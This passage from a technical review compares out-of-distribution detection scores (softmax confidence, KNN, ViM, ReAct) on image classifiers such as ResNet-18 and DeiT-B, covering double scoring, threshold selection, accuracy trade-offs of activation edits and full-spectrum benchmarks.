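Li and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and a DeiT-B vision transformer on ImageNet, using OpenOOD's near and far OOD sets. The table gives AURC for each score alone and DS-AURC for the same score paired with softmax confidence.

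| Network | Score | Near, alone | Near, paired | Far, alone | Far, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Softmax confidence | 20.3% | 20.2% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| | KNN | 22.1% | 19.7% | 34.7% | 33.5% |
| | ViM | 27.1% | 19.8% | 35.9% | 32.1% |
| | ReAct | 21.4% | 20.0% | 33.6% | 33.1% |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet | Softmax confidence | 24.1% | 24.1% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| | KNN | 26.1% | 22.9% | 10.3% | 7.9% |
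| | ViM | 30.0% | 23.2% | 14.0% | 8.2% |
| | ReAct | 29.1% | 23.9% | 13.2% | 9.3% |

On their own, KNN, ViM and ReAct are worse than softmax confidence on near-OOD images, and on ImageNet they are worse on far-OOD images too. When paired with softmax confidence, each does better than softmax confidence alone. The best pairing in the table lowers the far-OOD area by 13% on CIFAR-100 and 19% on ImageNet, but the near-OOD area by only 3% and 5%.

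DS-F1 changes even less. On CIFAR-100, the best of these pairings raises it from 67.42% to 67.67% on near-OOD images and from 57.03% to 58.94% on far-OOD images. On ImageNet, adding KNN leaves it at 70.55% on the near sets and raises it from 79.05% to 79.10% on the far sets, so a user who can choose the best threshold for softmax confidence gains almost nothing from KNN. The near and far values aren't comparable because F1 also depends on how many OOD images each test contains.

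The near-OOD result doesn't hold for every model. On DINOv3 ViT-L/16, a much larger transformer that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet, adding ReAct lowered the near-OOD area from 16.8% to 14.6%, a relative reduction of 13%. This is not far below the 18% reduction on the far-OOD sets.

SIRC and the plug-in rule did no better than softmax confidence on DeiT-B. With the residual as the feature score, both had areas of 24.5% on the near sets, slightly worse than the 24.1% for softmax confidence. The two methods also performed almost equally on CIFAR-100, so the plug-in rule's large advantage in Narasimhan and colleagues' tests did not appear here.

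Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier offer indirect support for using two scores. They ranked 22 scores by AURC, testing misclassification detection separately from OOD detection and comparing OOD images only with correctly labelled ID images. Softmax-based scores were best at detecting misclassified images, but different scores were usually best at detecting OOD images. On convolutional networks, energy and the maximum logit did best on near-OOD images, while the best scores on far-OOD images included NNGuide, which multiplies energy by a nearest-neighbour similarity. On fine-tuned transformers, ViM was among the best scores for far-OOD images.

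### The thresholds still have to be chosen

Under these measures, double scoring with the best thresholds always does at least as well as either score alone, because setting one threshold low enough to accept every image leaves only the other score. DS-F1 and DS-AURC also require choosing the thresholds on the test images, which a real user can't do.

Li and colleagues therefore ran a fairer test with softmax confidence and ReAct on a ResNet-18. They chose the thresholds using CIFAR-100 validation images and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, then tested with handwritten digits from MNIST as OOD data:

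| Scores | F1 with thresholds from validation | F1 with the best thresholds for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 24.4% | 27.2% |
| ReAct | 24.9% | 30.3% |
| Both | 26.0% | 31.9% |

The second score still improves on ReAct alone by 1.1 points. But choosing thresholds with the wrong kind of OOD image worsens the result by 5.9 points, so threshold selection matters much more here than adding a score.

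The classifier can also matter more than the detector. SURE+, a training recipe by Li and colleagues that combines stronger augmentation, averaged weights and other changes, raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.32% to 81.66%. It raised the near-OOD F1 from 67.42% to 70.67% with softmax confidence as the only score, over ten times the gain from adding KNN to the ordinary network. Higher accuracy doesn't always raise F1, however. CutMix raised accuracy to 77.81% but lowered the same F1 to 65.99%, because confidence became less reliable for telling right labels from wrong ones.

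### When losing accuracy is worth it

Counting both kinds of mistake together also shows when a system should accept the accuracy loss from an activation edit. If the system takes its labels from the edited network, ASH-S at 90% pruning lowers ImageNet accuracy by 1.15 points. But the average share of OOD images it accepts across the four test sets is 22.80%, compared with 58.41% for the energy score.

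Suppose a wrong label and an accepted OOD image cost the same, and the detector accepts 95% of ID images whether or not their labels are right. Let q be the share of OOD images among the inputs. The extra wrong labels and the avoided OOD answers balance when

0.95 × 1.15% × (1 − q) = (58.41% − 22.80%) × q

which gives q ≈ 3%. Among 10,000 inputs, 300 of them OOD, the edit adds about 106 wrong labels and avoids about 107 answers to OOD images. With fewer OOD images than that, plain energy makes fewer mistakes in total.

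The same calculation for other edits, using matched accuracies from earlier experiments, gives:

| Edit, with edited labels | Accuracy loss | Fall in OOD images accepted | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASH-S, ImageNet | 1.15 points | 35.61 points | 3.0% OOD |
| ReAct, ImageNet | 1.33 points | 26.98 points | 4.5% OOD |
| ASH-S, CIFAR-100 | 3.39 points | 33.45 points | 8.8% OOD |

The break-even point depends heavily on how much each error counts. If accepting an OOD image counts ten times as much as a wrong label, ASH-S on ImageNet is worthwhile when more than 0.3% of images are OOD. If it counts a tenth as much, the break-even point is about 23%.

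If the system keeps the original labels, the accuracy loss disappears and the break-even share in this calculation falls to zero. But the joint result could still get worse, because the edit can also change which ID images the detector rejects. This ResNet-50 mislabels 23.87% of ID images even without the edit. If the edited score accepted five percentage points more of these mislabeled images, and fewer of the correctly labeled ones, it would add 1.2 wrong answers per 100 ID images, about as many as the accuracy loss adds.

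ReAct's results suggest that this effect can occur in either direction. Li and colleagues list one accuracy for all their scores, so they apparently used the original classifier's labels throughout. On CIFAR-100, ReAct had a larger near-OOD area than plain energy (21.4% against 20.6%) but a smaller far-OOD area (33.6% against 34.6%). On DeiT-B, ReAct did better than energy on both, with a near-OOD area of 29.1% against 35.6%.

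### Blurred photos and drawings of familiar objects

Images can also differ from the training data but still show a known class, such as a blurred photo or a drawing of a goldfish. The OpenOOD benchmark by Zhang and colleagues has a "full-spectrum" test that adds such images to the ID side. For ImageNet, the added images include photos with blur, noise and other corruptions, artistic versions of ImageNet objects, and newly collected photos of the same classes. Detectors should accept all of these images and still reject images of unknown classes.

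Most detectors lose more than ten points of near-OOD AUROC on this test. They evidently respond to changes in style and image quality as well as to unknown objects, so a detector that looks reliable on clean photos may reject many familiar objects in out-of-focus ones.

Zhu and colleagues would count some of those rejections as successes. They think a detector should accept an image if the classifier labels it correctly and reject it otherwise, whether the image is clean, blurred, drawn or from an unknown class. Suppose a classifier labels 40 out of 100 sketches correctly. The full-spectrum test treats all 100 as images to accept, including the 60 mislabeled ones. A detector that rejected exactly those 60 would have a lower AUROC on that test, but it would be perfect by Zhu and colleagues' standard. Part of the ten-point fall may therefore come from rejecting images that the classifier would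 have mislabeled.

They tested nine scores on 45 ImageNet classifiers and eight datasets: the four usual OOD sets, ordinary validation images, newly collected photos, corrupted images and restyled ones. Their measure, the detection error rate, is the share of images on which the detector makes the wrong choice, either by rejecting a correct label or by accepting a wrong one. The threshold accepts 95% or 99% of the training images that the classifier labels correctly. For VGG19, an older convolutional network, the average error rates over the eight datasets were:

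| Score | Threshold accepting 95% | Threshold accepting 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 21.84% | 31.83% |
| Energy | 21.29% | 34.07% |
| ReAct | 21.19% | 33.70% |
| ViM | 57.61% | 68.34% |
| KNN | 72.66% | 72.95% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that no method consistently beats softmax confidence by a significant margin, and that the field may have overestimated its progress. The VGG19 results are consistent with this, since ReAct beats softmax confidence by only 0.65 points at one threshold and trails it by 1.87 at the other. KNN's result is mostly due to its failure on VGG19, where it accepted over 95% of the images in each OOD set. On Swin-B, a transformer, ViM had the best average at the 99% threshold, but it beat softmax confidence by only 0.14 points.

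Their standard suits a user who cares only about whether each answer is right, but it is less suitable for someone who also needs to know when conditions have changed. A classifier may label images correctly for weeks while its camera slowly goes out of focus, and a detector that accepts all of those images gives no warning before the mistakes begin.
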